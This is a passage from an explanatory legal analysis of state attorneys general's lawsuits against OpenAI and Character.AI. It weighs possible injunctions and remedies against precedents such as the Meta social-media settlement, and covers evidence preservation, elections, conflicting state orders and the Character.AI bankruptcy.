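The requested order may also be too vague. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court that covers Florida threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data-security programme, because it set no clear standard for judging compliance. A state judge is not bound by that decision but would face the same difficulty with "third-party approved safety guardrails", and would have to decide who could give the approval, what they should test and how much risk they could accept.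 The day after Florida filed, OpenAI signed the White House accord, promising an independent assessment of its controls. OpenAI could cite that promise as a reason for the judge not to intervene, but it gives the judge little security because nobody can enforce it.

Public nuisance may be a better basis than consumer protection for controlling how a company designs its product, since the usual remedy is an order to remove a continuing danger. New Mexico brought both claims against Meta. The jury decided the consumer-protection claim, and a judge then held that the platforms were a public nuisance. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) reports that the judge ordered $567 million for youth mental health and five years of supervised changes, including time limits and no overnight notifications for minors, and compliance reports to the court twice a year.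 The jury's penalty brought the total to $942 million.

However, the judge declined to require strict age verification, citing judicial restraint, and left that choice to the legislature. Another court may be unwilling to supervise AI development before a trial, given that this judge would not impose age verification even after finding a nuisance. Some state courts also reject broad nuisance claims over lawful products. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court reversed a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids.

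In April 2026, a California judge granted a much narrower order against OpenAI in a private case. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the company had to keep one man's account suspended for a few weeks, after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her. The judge knew which account was involved and could easily check whether OpenAI had obeyed. Texas's narrower request has the same problem as Florida's, because a judge would still have to define what the outside evaluator should require.

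### What the states won from Meta

The Meta settlement of August 2026 shows what states can get without a final ruling. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta in federal court. They alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively, had misled the public about the risks and had collected data from children under 13 without parental consent. Four of the states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial on 18 August 2026. Meta settled eight days later, before the trial reached a verdict. The New Mexico jury had already found against Meta in March.

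Buchanan (2026), in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, reports that Meta will pay up to $18 billion over ten years. The states put the total at about $17 billion. About 30% depends on what YouTube and TikTok do. At least $12.1 billion is guaranteed, according to Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. Florida refused to join, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts".

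The states will receive the rest of Meta's money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features, including a one-hour daily limit for minors, and together pay a matching sum. Some of Meta's own limits would then also become stricter. A settlement with OpenAI could use similar conditions to respond to the company's call for industry-wide rules. But part of the result for the states would then depend on companies that have not agreed to the terms.

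The settlement's other terms are more specific than anything in the White House accord. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports about harmful content within six hours. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that an independent auditor will have broad access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The accord also requires an outside assessor, but the reported text does not give the assessor a right to contact a state.

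Meta also accepted an injunction against further deceptive statements about its safety features. A federal judge approved the consent judgment on the day the parties announced it, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026). If Meta makes a false claim about its time limits, the states can ask the court to hold it in contempt instead of starting another deception case.

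Meta's settlement gives OpenAI a reason to take the states seriously, particularly because their claims against OpenAI also concern addictive design, misleading assurances and children's data. It does not establish that those claims are legally correct, because a settlement creates no precedent and Meta may have paid to avoid a damaging trial or to end dozens of cases at once. Meta also settled after years of litigation in which the states obtained internal documents, while OpenAI's accusers have so far relied heavily on public sources.

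The facts also differ, because a daily time limit is a sensible remedy for compulsive scrolling, but a teenager can get dangerous advice from a chatbot in two minutes. A comparable AI settlement would need to require testing of the chatbot's answers. For example, an auditor could hold thousands of test conversations about self-harm and report how often the safeguards failed.

### Evidence, lawyers and elections

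The attorneys general have tried to secure the evidence early. In its August letter about the Hugging Face attack, the coalition led by Iowa warned Altman that OpenAI could face sanctions if it failed to preserve documents, according to Forkast. The letter covered pre-release models as well as policies and testing procedures. Preserving the models matters because an expert can then put the same questions to the version that advised a particular teenager. If only the transcript survives, OpenAI can say that the answer was a rare mistake, and the state may be unable to check.

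Even with full access, a state needs people who can interpret what it receives. An office used to reading emails and sales figures may have to evaluate training records, monitoring logs and safety-test statistics. It can hire experts for a trial, but it would need them again to check whether the company was following an injunction. The Meta settlement gives some of that work to an auditor. Florida and Texas share an outside lawyer from Keller Postman, a private firm that gives their attorneys general more lawyers, and the two states can share the cost of learning about OpenAI's systems.

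If an outside law firm's fee depends on how much money the state recovers, the firm has a financial reason to prefer a large payment to strict conduct terms. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), California's supreme court allowed public authorities to hire lawyers on this basis in nuisance cases, provided that government lawyers kept control of the important decisions, including any settlement.

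OpenAI may also have more reason to settle than its legal arguments suggest. As theinnovationattorney points out, a company preparing to go public must disclose significant investigations and lawsuits to investors. An injunction that changed how ChatGPT responds to distressed users, or how OpenAI trains it, could worry investors more than a fine. The attorneys general can use that pressure, but a company could also settle quickly on weak terms to remove the uncertainty.

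Elections can interrupt a case that takes several years. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and did not get a verdict until March 2026. Ken Paxton's term as Texas attorney general ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide how hard to pursue the suit he filed in October, and could drop it, settle it or ask for different orders. An attorney general who wants to campaign on a victory may also prefer an early settlement to a better one after the election.

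Party differences have been less of an obstacle to working together than might be expected. Republican and Democratic attorneys general jointly settled with Meta, and attorneys general from both parties are suing OpenAI. They may still find it harder to agree on remedies, because a Republican office that dislikes regulation might accept parental controls but not a permanent auditor.

### Overlapping orders and the federal inquiry

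With at least twelve states suing OpenAI, the company could face conflicting court orders. Suppose one judge requires it to verify every user's age with an identity document, while another forbids it to keep identity documents. OpenAI might be able to obey both by deleting each document immediately after checking it, unless the first judge also requires records for an audit. It could run a different version of ChatGPT in each state, but people travel and can hide their location. It would more likely apply the strictest workable rule everywhere, which would give one state's judge considerable influence over users elsewhere.

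Overlap is less of a problem for penalties, because each state can count its own residents. But twelve modest penalties can add up to a very large total. A judge in the twelfth case might reasonably consider what OpenAI had already paid when deciding how much more is needed to deter it. A joint settlement would solve most of these problems, but the eight states that sued in October filed separately partly to avoid one.

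The FTC's own inquiry overlaps with the states' investigations. The agency's reported October demands also went to Anthropic, which no state is known to have sued over its chatbot. An FTC order would apply nationwide, and federal law lets the agency share what it collects with state enforcers that agree to keep it confidential. The states could therefore use documents they had failed to get themselves.

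State attorneys general cannot rely on the FTC, because an FTC investigation may end without any action. If the FTC settled first, OpenAI would probably argue that the states no longer needed injunctions. That argument might succeed for terms identical to those in the settlement, but it would not remove the states' claims for penalties.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Even a strong case can be worth little if the company runs out of money. On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice about the possible sale of Character Technologies, which was already in bankruptcy. The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some chatbot features. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states warned that these measures were incomplete and not compulsory, and that a buyer could reverse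 them.

The warning applies to voluntary commitments generally. A company that bought Character.AI for its software and user conversations might decide that teenagers are the most promising customers, and it would not have promised to exclude them. The states could sue the buyer if it misled parents or treated children unfairly, but they would need evidence of the buyer's own conduct.

Filing for bankruptcy normally pauses litigation against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public. Kentucky can therefore continue its lawsuit to seek an injunction and a ruling on how much the company owes. It can collect the money only through the bankruptcy, where it has to compete with other creditors. If the company is liquidated, penalties that do not compensate for an actual loss rank behind the claims of ordinary creditors, so Kentucky might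 win a large penalty and receive nothing.

The states have more influence over the sale. After Toysmart tried to sell its customer list, Congress added protections for personal information to the bankruptcy code. The judge generally has to consider a report from an independent privacy ombudsman before approving a sale that would break the company's privacy policy. The 40 attorneys general reserved their right to challenge any sale or bankruptcy plan.

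Safety limits have no equivalent protection, so the states need to get them written into the terms of the sale. A judge could approve a sale on condition that the buyer keeps minors out of open-ended chats, and the states could then ask the court to enforce that condition. If the terms said only that the buyer "shares Character.AI's commitment to safety," the states would have almost nothing to enforce.
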